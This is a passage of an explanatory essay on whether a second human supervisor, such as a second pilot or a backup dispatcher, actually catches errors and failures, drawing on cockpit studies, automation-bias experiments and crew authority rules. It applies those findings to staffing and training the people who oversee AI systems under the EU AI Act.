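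Many European pilots disliked the measure. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To stop pilots from dominating the result, EASA also analysed a smaller group of 268 that gave more weight to airlines, authorities and unions. In this group, 81 considered the measure effective and appropriate, and 165 did not. Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned harm to security, followed by new safety risks, extra work and stress for cabin crew, and distraction. As alternatives, they most often proposed better medical and psychological checks and support from fellow pilots. Others suggested changing the door procedures or putting a toilet inside the cockpit.

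EASA cautioned that the respondents might not represent the industry. The survey recorded opinions about the measure, not its effect on safety. Even so, EASA relaxed its advice in July 2016. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that airlines were to assess the risk and could then decide whether to keep two people in the cockpit.

EASA reversed that decision on 18 May 2026. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (EASA, 2026) again recommends having two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. The main reason EASA gives is illness rather than murder. If the only pilot in the cockpit is incapacitated, the aircraft may fly unmonitored for a long time, and the crew could lose control of it. EASA cites four events since 2012 in which one pilot was alone, including Germanwings and a Lufthansa incident in 2024. It concludes that the policy has not created risks greater than that of a pilot being locked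 out, based on experience in the United States, China and Japan, where such policies are mandatory, and at European airlines that adopted them voluntarily.

EASA gives no figures for that comparison, and these events are so rare that accident statistics are unlikely to settle the matter. The argument is still persuasive because the measure requires few resources and addresses a known way of losing the backup that a second pilot provides. The measure remains a recommendation, and national authorities can accept a different arrangement if the airline demonstrates that it is at least as safe.

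The flight attendant's main jobs are to operate the door, avoid distracting the pilot and raise the alarm. They don't replace the missing pilot, and EASA says they should not sit in a pilot's seat. On the Germanwings flight, a flight attendant could not have been expected to fly the aircraft but might have let the captain back in, though the first officer could have tried to stop the attendant by force.

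Two-person cockpits also can't prevent every deliberate act, since a pilot can make a fatal input with a colleague in the next seat. Some people have suspected a deliberate act in the crash of Air India Flight 171, which killed 260 people after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, but investigators have not established it. In July 2026, the Indian government said investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of the fuel control switches and were still examining the thrust control module (IANS, *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane*, 2026). A year after the crash, the investigators had no date for a final report (Gokulan, *One year after India's deadliest air disaster*).

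### A spare for someone who supervises an automated system

Organisations that rely on a human supervisor also need to plan for that person's absence. Suppose a company has 500 supervisors who each work 2,000 hours a year and have the 1% yearly risk of incapacitation allowed for airline pilots. It should expect this to happen to about one of them at work each year. Supervisors will much more often be missing for ordinary reasons, such as a lost internet connection or a toilet break.

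Whether a backup supervisor must be present, as a second pilot is, depends on how long the system can safely run without supervision. If software controls the chemicals added to a town's water, a wrong dose would take three hours to reach any homes, and an alarm sounds when the supervisor stops responding, then a qualified colleague who lives half an hour away may be enough. If software assigns ambulances to emergency calls, a bad assignment could kill someone within minutes, and a colleague at home would have to notice the problem, log in and learn which crews were where. That service needs a second dispatcher who is already following the calls, or a simple manual procedure that other staff can start at once.

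In either case, a backup supervisor must be qualified on the system, have current information and have permission to intervene, so a name on an emergency contact list is not enough. Someone or something must also detect that the first supervisor has stopped paying attention, which is difficult if the job is mostly watching a screen in silence. The two-communication rule is easy to copy. A colleague could ask at intervals what the system is doing and step in if the answers stop making sense. The two people should also not depend on the same power supply or network connection.

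To protect against a malicious supervisor, the spare also needs to be able to stop the system even if the person on duty tries to prevent it. If the ambulance supervisor can cancel a colleague's login, that colleague can be locked out, as the Germanwings captain was.

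## Whether a second person catches what the first one misses

A second pilot is a weaker safeguard against the first pilot's errors than against the first pilot falling ill, but does catch some mistakes. The number caught depends heavily on what researchers count. In three cockpit studies, the share of errors that someone corrected ranged from 18% to 63%. In several laboratory experiments, two people monitoring an automated system did no better than one.

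### How pilots check each other

Airlines write the checks into their operating manuals, so pilots don't have to decide for themselves when to look at each other's work. Suppose a controller clears a flight to descend from 31,000 to 24,000 feet. Under procedures like those that Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, observed at three airlines, the crew would do roughly this:

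1. One pilot enters 24,000 in the autopilot's control panel and says the number aloud.
2. The other pilot reads the new altitude on the flight display and confirms it.
3. At 25,000 feet, the monitoring pilot calls "one thousand to go".
4. Both pilots watch the autopilot level the aircraft.

A chime also sounds as the aircraft nears the chosen altitude. Dismukes and Berman counted the callout as a failure if the pilot made it only after the chime, because it was then no longer independent of the aircraft's own systems. Similarly, the pilot who types in a route change waits for the other to confirm it before activating it.

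Most routine checklists are a second pass over work the pilots have already done. A pilot first sets the switches in a fixed order, known as a flow. The monitoring pilot then reads out the most important items. When the monitoring pilot reads "landing gear", the flying pilot looks at the indicator and answers "down, three green", meaning that each part of the gear has a green light showing it is locked down. The monitoring pilot then looks as well. But pilots use emergency checklists too rarely to know the steps by heart, so usually one pilot reads each step and the responsible pilot then carries it out.

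Airlines also define some deviations in advance and require the monitoring pilot to announce them. For example, if the speed or engine thrust isn't steady at 500 feet on the approach, the monitoring pilot must call "unstable" and the crew must break off the landing and go around. A fixed limit makes the call easier for a first officer who is reluctant to correct a captain, because the first officer only has to report a number.

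### The arithmetic of two checkers

The value of a second checker depends on how often each person misses an error and on whether they tend to miss the same ones. If the first person misses a share p1 of errors, the second misses a share p2, and the correlation between their misses is r, then:

chance that both miss = p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The formula comes from rearranging the definition of correlation. Each checker scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If the two are independent, both miss with probability p1p2. The covariance is the actual probability that both miss minus p1p2, and r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)).

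For two people who each miss 30% of errors:

| Correlation (r) | Both miss | Share of the first person's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

If the two people's misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second person still catches about a third of the errors the first one misses, but more than twice as many errors get past both of them as would if their misses were independent.

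Correlation multiplies the rate of joint failure by even more when each checker is very reliable. Engineers have met this problem in safety systems that run two different programs side by side. If each program fails once in 1,000 demands, *Reasoning about the Reliability* warns against claiming that both will fail only once in a million, because experiments have shown that such programs can't be assumed to fail independently. With a correlation of only 0.01, the formula gives 11 joint failures in a million.

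Two people's misses can be correlated even if they never talk to each other, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose half of all errors are easy, so that anyone misses 5% of them, and half are hard, so that anyone misses 55%. Each person misses 30% overall. Two people working separately will both miss 0.25% of the easy errors and about 30% of the hard ones, or about 15% of all errors. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3.

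People can also make less effort because others share responsibility for a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Loafing raises p1 and p2 and may leave r at zero. Suppose two people would each miss 30% of errors alone, but each misses 55% when they work together. If r is zero, the pair will miss about 30% of errors, so the second person will have added nothing.

### What investigators found after accidents

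*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, covers 37 cases between 1978 and 1990 in which the NTSB had already found the crew at least partly at fault. One was officially classified as an incident rather than an accident. Investigators identified 302 errors. Of these, 232 were primary errors, such as skipping a checklist, and the other 70 were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's primary error.

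In 31 of the 37 cases, at least one error went unchallenged. Most of the unchallenged errors were serious. The NTSB had already named 53 of them as causes of the accident and another 12 as contributing factors. In 19 cases, nobody challenged the last causal error, which was often made at the crew's final chance to avoid the accident.

The 30% obtained by dividing 70 by 232 is not the rate at which crews miss each other's errors. When a pilot made several similar errors in quick succession, the NTSB counted only one failure to challenge them, and for some errors it lacked the evidence to say whether anyone had objected. More importantly, the study includes only flights that went badly wrong. If a first officer notices a wrong altitude and the captain corrects it, there is usually nothing to investigate. ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, in which the pilots' union argues against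 single-pilot flying, acknowledges that nobody keeps statistics on accidents that pilots averted.

The kinds of error that crews let pass are more informative.

| Primary error | Number | Unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as omitting a checklist | 73 | 11 |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing an unstable approach | 51 | 28 |
| Situational awareness | 19 | 13 |

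A colleague who notices a skipped checklist can point to the written rule it breaks, but a bad decision can seem reasonable to a colleague who has the same mistaken idea of the situation. In 20 of the 28 unchallenged tactical decisions, the error was a failure to act, and there may have been no obvious moment at which to object. In one accident, the captain did not work out how far the remaining fuel would take the aircraft. The first officer was worried about the fuel but did not say so in time.

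In that case, the second pilot had noticed the problem. In most of the others, the NTSB could not tell whether the second crew member had missed the error or had seen it and kept quiet. Better displays might help a pilot who hasn't noticed an error, but they would do little for one who is afraid to mention it.

### What an observer saw on ordinary flights

Someone has to sit in the cockpit to see what crews catch on flights that end safely. Berman, who is also an airline pilot, did this on 60 flights and tried to record every deviation from procedure, however minor. Dismukes and Berman report 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, but the pilots had so many opportunities to deviate that the error rate was probably well below 1%.

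Only 18% of the deviations were corrected. The pilot who had not made the deviation made 63% of those corrections, and so corrected about 11% of all deviations. The rest came from the pilot who had made the deviation or from other people, such as air traffic controllers.

The rate varied greatly with the type of deviation, as these examples show:

| Deviation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
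| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Aircraft system set wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Late or missing callout | 211 | 12 |
| Missing verification | 113 | 1 |
| Checklist read without doing the flow first | 48 | 1 |

Crews usually caught a wrong autopilot setting but hardly ever objected when a colleague skipped a check. That is partly because skipped checks seldom have a visible effect. If nobody says "one thousand to go", the autopilot will normally still level off at the right altitude. In a closer analysis of 31 of the flights, 89% of deviations had no noticeable outcome apart from weakening a safeguard. Complaining about each one would soon make the cockpit tense.

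Other deviations were more serious. About 9% of the total put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed. Eleven approaches were unstable, and in eight of them the crew continued past the final limit and landed, although the rule required them to go around. All eight became stable before landing, one of them only 200 feet above the ground.

Some of the shortcuts Berman saw let pilots skip a check while appearing to do it. In 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or said it was correct when it wasn't. When pilots skipped the flow and went straight to the checklist, they went over the switches once instead of twice, and never checked items that were only in the flow.

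Both pilots on the Helios flight of 2005 lost consciousness after failing to notice that the cabin pressurisation had been left on manual, apparently by a maintenance worker. They missed the setting during their preflight preparation and again during two checklists. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) uses an imagined captain to show how easily this can happen. The first officer reads out "Pressurization?", and the captain looks at the selector for the landing altitude and answers "Set". The answer sounds complete, although the captain has looked at only one of the controls involved. Dismukes and Berman recommend that airlines avoid checklist items that cover several controls, and specify a separate response for each control where they can't avoid them.

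Other accidents followed the same pattern. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) counts 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and then failed to catch the omission with the checklist meant to reveal it.

Other researchers have found higher rates of correction. In line operations safety audits, trained observers on normal flights record how crews deal with errors. Dismukes and Berman cite one such study, by Klinect and colleagues in 1999, in which crews caught 36% of errors. They also cite a 2006 simulator study by Thomas and Petrilli, in which crews detected and managed 63%. Berman's figure is probably lower partly because it includes very minor deviations. When Dismukes and Berman left out lapses in checklists and monitoring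 and counted only errors in flying and operating the aircraft, the rate was 35%, almost the same as in the audits.

That 35% doesn't show that pilots' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even though it matches that row in the earlier table, because nobody knows how many of these errors the second pilot would have missed when checking alone. A pilot who misses 65% of a colleague's errors might be looking at the same misleading display, or might be busy with the radio. Berman was also the only observer on each flight, so nobody could verify the counts, and an observer cannot tell when a pilot notices an error but decides to say nothing.

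### Two people watching one machine

Experimenters can compare pairs with people working alone, which cockpit observers can't. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes a test of whether pairs resist automation bias better than individuals. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 two-person crews. They used a simple flight simulation with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and map were always correct, and the students knew this.

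In the pairs, the "pilot" steered with a joystick and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped monitor the gauges while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other work. On average, participants failed to respond to 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either figure.

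If the co-pilots had been as watchful as people working alone, and had missed events independently of their partners, the pairs would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events on average. The arithmetic problems probably made the co-pilots less watchful, but the experiment was probably large enough to reveal a benefit of this size. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the findings in 2000.

Another experiment in Skitka's report suggests that the aid caused the problem. People who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to signal, while people without it missed 0.18. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100, because it was usually right. Participants had come to rely on its alerts to know when to look, and a second person who relied on them in the same way could not compensate for missing alerts.

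There is less evidence about professional pilots. Mosier and colleagues studied aircrews in 2001 and found no obvious advantage for teams, according to a later summary by researchers in Berlin. Skitka mentions a NASA simulation in which automation bias persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots, but the simulation had no comparable group of pilots flying alone.

### Less effort, or the same blind spots?

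Skitka's experiment did not record how carefully each person checked, so it could not show why the second person had helped so little. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) measured how often people checked, as did *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013). People who believed a partner was monitoring the same system checked it less often than people who believed they were alone, and were more likely to miss failures. Neither study directly compared a pair's combined performance with one person's.

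Cymek, Jahn and Manzey made that comparison in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. In one of three simultaneous tasks, an automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. Participants could click to see the underlying data, and a full check meant opening two readings within a few seconds. Partners sat side by side with a partition between them and were not allowed to talk. They knew only the team's result would count.

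People working alone fully checked an average of 112 out of 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked about 85 each. Together, partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone, although an experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit.

People working alone left 22% of the diagnoses unchecked, so two of them working independently would have covered about 137 of the 144. The real pairs covered 125, losing about half of the possible gain from a second person. They fell short because each partner checked less, only 59% of the diagnoses. Two independent people checking at that rate would have covered about 119, so the partners' gaps did not coincide more often than chance would predict. The experiment measured only whether people looked, because the automation never failed. Two people who both look at a misleading reading can still draw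 the same wrong conclusion.

The pairs' advantage was clearest in the first eight minutes and was almost gone for most of the rest of the session. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, perhaps because they had become quicker at the task, while people with partners checked slightly less.

In two further experiments, Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether expecting individual feedback would reduce loafing. Some people in pairs were told that only the team's performance would be evaluated, while others expected feedback on their own performance. Those evaluated only as a team each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, so two of them together did better than one. Manzey and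 colleagues had also found that the prospect of feedback reduced loafing.

### Checking after a reliable colleague or robot

In many workplaces, the second person checks after the first has finished, so they can learn how reliable the first person is. Cymek and Manzey tested this in 2022 by having one person inspect chemical products after another had inspected them. When the first checker made almost no mistakes, the second gradually checked less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

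In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the first checker with a robot. Their 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others saw red marks on the images and believed they came from a robot arm that had inspected the boards first. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images but missed five defects among the last 80. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, and people checking after the robot found 3.3.

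Both groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered roughly 90% of it, and reported trying equally hard. The researchers suggest that people who checked after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an employer could not detect the problem by recording how long people spend on each check. The finding is tentative, because the sample was small and the reported p value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

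A second checker can be useful even when less attentive. The robot missed 5 of 96 defects, about 5%. If a person checking after it found 3.3 of those five on average and accepted the robot's correct marks, about 2% of the defects would remain. People working alone missed about 20%. The robot's inspection was staged, so these figures don't measure how well real robots perform, but the comparison shows why an employer should consider the errors that get past both checkers as well as the second checker's effort.

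### What makes the second check more independent

Real crews correct a fair share of errors, whereas the laboratory pairs did little or no better than individuals, but the studies measured different things. Crews did best at catching a colleague's visible mistakes, such as a wrong number in the autopilot panel. The experimenters mostly tested whether people would notice when a machine failed to raise an alarm or raised a false one. Crews are also bad at noticing when something is missing. They corrected only 13 of the 324 callouts and verifications that pilots made late or left out.

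Unlike cockpit crews, the laboratory pairs were also mostly students with a few minutes' practice, and nobody required them to read out entries or confirm each other's actions. The experiments are therefore a good test of adding a second person at the same screen, but not of the full cockpit procedure. Four features of that procedure could make the second check more independent, and researchers have tested some much more than others.

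Skitka's pairs had separate roles and still did no better, so dividing the work is not enough by itself. On real flights, Dismukes and Berman found that monitoring pilots corrected a larger share of the flying pilot's deviations than flying pilots did of theirs. Monitoring captains corrected 28% of the flying first officer's deviations, and monitoring first officers corrected 12% of the flying captain's. Flying pilots corrected less than 9% of the monitoring pilot's deviations. None of these studies compared pairs with separate roles to pairs with the same role.

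A second person with separate information should be better able to catch an error in the first person's source. Pilots compare their two altimeters for this reason, since one pilot may have set an altimeter incorrectly. If both people rely on the same source, its errors could mislead them both. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 45.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

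The radiologists worked alone, but we can estimate the effect on a pair. If two of the experienced readers saw the same wrong suggestion and were otherwise independent, both would be wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 3% if each performed at the higher rate. If only one of them had seen the suggestion, both would be wrong about 10% of the time. The pair experiments did not test this, because both partners had access to the same data. Separate information also helps only people who look at it, and in Skitka's simulation the correct reading was on the screen the whole time.

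Spoken checks force a pilot to say something that the other can compare with the instruments. A missing answer is also easier to notice than a missing glance. The evidence for spoken checks is weaker than their importance in the cockpit would suggest. Johnson, in *Human Error and Group Work*, quotes research in which the captains of better-performing crews voiced more of their plans, but good captains may simply talk more. The 43 checklist answers that Berman recorded as careless or wrong show that people can also say the right words without checking. None of the studies described here tested spoken checks by requiring callouts from some pairs and not from others.

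Researchers have tested individual accountability most directly, and it has the best results in pairs, at least among laboratory participants. The results for professional pilots are less clear. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on pilots in a simulator and found no significant change in performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. In the Berlin experiments, sharing the task removed people's expectation that someone would see their individual results, and accountability restored it. Professional pilots may already have that expectation, so imposing accountability on them would have less effect.

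In Skitka's experiment, students who had learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. But learning about the bias did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce. Telling students that they must verify each instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside it, made no significant difference.

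### Measuring the overlap

An organisation that uses two reviewers can estimate how correlated their misses are by planting known errors in ordinary work and having both check it separately. Suppose it plants 200 errors. One reviewer misses 60, the other misses 50, and both miss the same 32. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 15. The correlation is therefore about 0.43.

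The organisation could then repeat the test after telling the reviewers they are working as a pair. If each person's miss rate rises, they are probably loafing, and individual feedback is the best-supported remedy. If the miss rates stay the same but both keep missing the same errors, feedback on effort is unlikely to help much, and one of them needs different information or a different way of checking.

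## Authority, training and blame

A second pilot who notices a mistake also needs the skill to correct it and permission to intervene. Aviation law gives the captain the final say, so airlines have to teach first officers to challenge the captain's decisions.

### The captain's authority and its danger

eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* allows the captain to break the general flight rules as far as necessary in an emergency that needs immediate action, but the captain must explain why in writing if the FAA asks. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also gives airline captains full authority over the rest of the crew, including over work the captain isn't licensed to do.

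Giving one pilot final authority prevents deadlock when two pilots disagree about a decision such as diverting, which they must make before the fuel runs out. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the airline pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport because pilots can make decisions independently. The association represents pilots, so it has an interest in defending their authority. A captain's final authority can also make the captain's mistakes very hard to stop.

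On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 was waiting to take off from a foggy runway in Tenerife while a Pan American 747 was still taxiing along it. The KLM captain began to move the throttles forward but stopped when the first officer pointed out that they had no clearance. Moments later, while the first officer was reading back the route to the controller, the captain started the take-off anyway. This time the first officer did not tell him to stop. The flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway, and the captain replied emphatically that it was. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident.

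The captain was a senior KLM instructor who had recently tested the first officer on the 747. Both junior crew members had raised the right concern, but neither pressed it once the take-off was under way.

### Learning to object and to take over

Airlines developed crew resource management in the early 1980s in response to accidents like this one, and it became compulsory for all pilots in 1995, according to Becker and Ayton's *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (2024). Under eCFR's *Training Program*, US airlines can't use a pilot who has not completed the training, and they must teach new captains about conflict resolution.

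Some courses teach a sequence called PACE, which the aviation psychologist Robert Besco published in the 1990s. The letters stand for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A first officer whose captain is approaching the runway too fast might proceed like this:

1. Probe: "Are you planning to slow down soon?"
2. Alert: "We're 20 knots too fast."
3. Challenge: "Captain, we need to go around now."
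4. Emergency: the first officer says "I have control" and breaks off the landing.

Because the airline has taught both pilots the sequence, the captain knows that a first officer who uses it is following procedure and not being insubordinate. The regulation on the captain's authority gives the first officer no equivalent power, so permission to use the sequence has to come from the airline's procedures.

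Pilots get less practice at the last step than at the first three. Becker and Ayton report that the FAA first advised airlines in 2022 to train pilots of every rank to take control while monitoring and to respond properly when a colleague does so. European rules required such training only for captains who instruct. Air Pilots' *Effective Monitoring* (2025) warns that training often gives too little attention to monitoring in general.

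### What a first officer must be able to do

The general US minimum for a second in command is fairly low. Angle of Attack's *Second-in-command Qualifications* reproduces section 61.55, which requires at least a private pilot certificate, and an instrument rating for flights under IFR. In the previous 12 months, the pilot must also have studied the aircraft type, made three take-offs and landings in it or in a simulator, practised flying with an engine out and had crew resource management training. A pilot can get a second-in-command rating for the type without a practical test.

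Airlines must meet stricter rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces. Both pilots need a full rating for the aircraft type and an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 flying hours.

| US airline requirement | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experience in airline or similar flying | 1,000 hours | None |
| Supervised flying on a first jet type | 25 hours | 25 hours |
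| Total flying on a new type within 120 days | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Main test | Every 12 months | Every 24 months, or a simulator course instead |
| Additional test or simulator training | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| Take-offs and landings in the last 90 days | 3 | 3 |

Many large US airlines follow FAA-approved programmes with different schedules. An airline can't normally pair two newcomers, because one pilot must have at least 75 hours on the aircraft type. Pilots who fail a proficiency check can't fly for the airline until they pass. Those who miss the 90-day requirement in eCFR's *Pilot qualification* must requalify under supervision, which includes a take-off with a simulated engine failure.

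These tests don't catch every weakness. In 2019, the first officer of Atlas Air Flight 3591, a Boeing 767 cargo flight, was flying when someone accidentally activated the go-around mode. According to the probable cause quoted in Aviation Week's *Wrong Right-Seater*, the first officer became disoriented and pushed the nose down, and the captain failed to monitor the aircraft adequately. All three people on board died. The NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water, Atlas Air Inc. Flight 3591* (2020) lists the airline's evaluation of the first officer and the industry's hiring process among the safety issues.

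Scheduled tests may also make pilots look better prepared than they are. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with a stall, a sudden wind change and an engine failure. The pilots responded consistently when the events came as they did in training, but much less so when they were surprised.

### Whether it matters which pilot is flying

Pilots usually swap roles after each flight, so captains and first officers should each be flying in about half of all accidents. Becker and Ayton examined 841 accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2020 and found the captain flying in 597 of them, or 71%. The captain was also flying in 72 of the 90 fatal events. The pattern held in all five world regions they compared.

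Earlier research supports this. *Command and Control* (Beveridge, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 studies, and 16 of them linked crews' performance to which pilot had which role. *Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises the review's three explanations: a captain who is flying has less attention left for decisions, a less experienced first officer is worse at spotting errors, and a junior colleague may hesitate to correct a senior one.

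A simulator study by Behrend and Dehais, which Becker and Ayton describe, supports the last two explanations. The 62 pilots faced a tailwind that called for a go-around, and only about half went around. Captains and first officers did not differ significantly when they were flying, but captains were more likely than first officers to call off the landing when they were monitoring.

Becker and Ayton's 71% probably exaggerates the effect of rank, for several reasons:

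- They could identify the flying pilot in only 37% of the 2,293 relevant events.
- They usually counted the captain as flying if the captain had taken over before the accident or if both pilots were using the controls. When they reassigned all 107 such events to first officers, the captains' share fell to 58%.
- They checked that captains fly half the time by looking at 30 collisions with birds and other wildlife, in which the captain was flying 14 times. A sample that small is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 28% to 66%.
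- Captains may fly more of the difficult landings. US rules require the captain to land in poor visibility, strong crosswinds or on a wet runway if the first officer has under 100 hours on the type and the captain isn't a check pilot. Wildlife collisions also happen in good weather, so they would not reveal this difference.

Even the 58% figure is significantly more than half, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The data also can't separate the effect of the captain's workload from that of the first officer's reluctance to speak. The captains' share rose between 2000 and 2020, which is discouraging for crew resource management. This doesn't show that the training failed, because the figure is only a share of events, and the overall rate of fatal accidents was much lower than in earlier decades.

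Some researchers advise captains to hand over the controls when the workload rises. In Becker and Ayton's sample, 52 of the 55 announced changes of control instead went from the first officer to the captain. Beveridge questioned the thinking behind this in an interview with PsyPost, asking why airlines consider inexperienced first officers better at supervising a task than at doing it. An organisation overseeing AI could apply Beveridge's reasoning by having a junior employee do the work with the AI and a senior one check it. But Becker and Ayton acknowledge that a captain who only monitored could gradually lose the ability to fly.

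### How automation erodes skill

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The crew could have kept the aircraft steady by holding a suitable pitch and engine power. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift.

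The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The other co-pilot took control, but the first took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not take over. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

Among other problems, the French investigators' 2012 report on the crash of Air France Flight 447 found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. People often cite the crash as an example of automation eroding pilots' skills, but the co-pilots could not have lost that particular skill. US airline pilots must now train in a simulator every two years to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall.

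Tests of working pilots provide better evidence of skill loss. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots as they flew an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots and found that their manual control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. These mental skills matter more to most AI overseers than manual control does.

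Doctors may lose skills in a similar way. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

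The study was not a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the decline. The 95% confidence interval for the decline was also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If AI did cause the decline, a rule requiring doctors to perform a certain number of colonoscopies would not have prevented it, because they were performing them throughout. The rule would have needed to set a minimum number performed without AI. The pilots' 90-day rule has a similar gap, since it sets a minimum number of take-offs and landings but not how much of each approach a pilot must fly by hand.

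### What the EU requires of AI overseers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight of high-risk systems between the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14(4), the supplier must provide the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
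- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

Together, the two articles cover much of what makes a second pilot useful, including the power to intervene. But they don't specify any hours of experience, supervised practice, tests or recent work without the AI. They also don't define how much authority is enough. For example, an official might be allowed to override a recommendation but have to justify each override to a manager, while accepting the recommendation takes one click.

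The AI Act covers uses as different as hiring and border control, so no single number of hours would suit them all. Aviation regulators have an easier task because they can set requirements for each type of aircraft. An employer could still set its own requirements for overseers. A benefits office might, for example, require new overseers to decide 50 cases under supervision, pass a yearly test containing planted errors and handle ten cases a month without AI. These numbers are illustrative, and the office would have to check whether the requirements kept overseers' error rates down.

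Training can't always provide the understanding that Article 14(4) calls for. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that some AI systems are so opaque that no amount of theoretical training would let a pilot follow their reasoning unless the systems also explained it. If such a system doesn't explain its reasoning, the supplier has to change it.

### Blame without control

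Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In one of Elish's examples, Air France 447, public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and then suddenly returned control to them.

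Htin applies the argument to AI oversight, citing the safety driver whom prosecutors charged after a fatal Uber test-car crash. Social workers who use predictive tools face a similar problem. People may blame them for ignoring the data if they override a tool and a child is harmed, or for the bias if they follow the tool and it discriminates.

The usual reply is that oversight works only if a named person is responsible for it. People have a reason to check a decision they will have to explain, and a captain responsible for the aircraft has a reason to refuse an unsafe departure. The Berlin experiments on monitoring in pairs give this some support, because people checked more when they expected feedback on their own performance.

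In those experiments, accountability made people use underlying data that they could already access. It would do much less for a reviewer who has 20 seconds per case and can't see the file, and blaming that reviewer would be unfair and ineffective. Naming a responsible person is therefore worthwhile only if the organisation also gives that person the time, information and authority to act.

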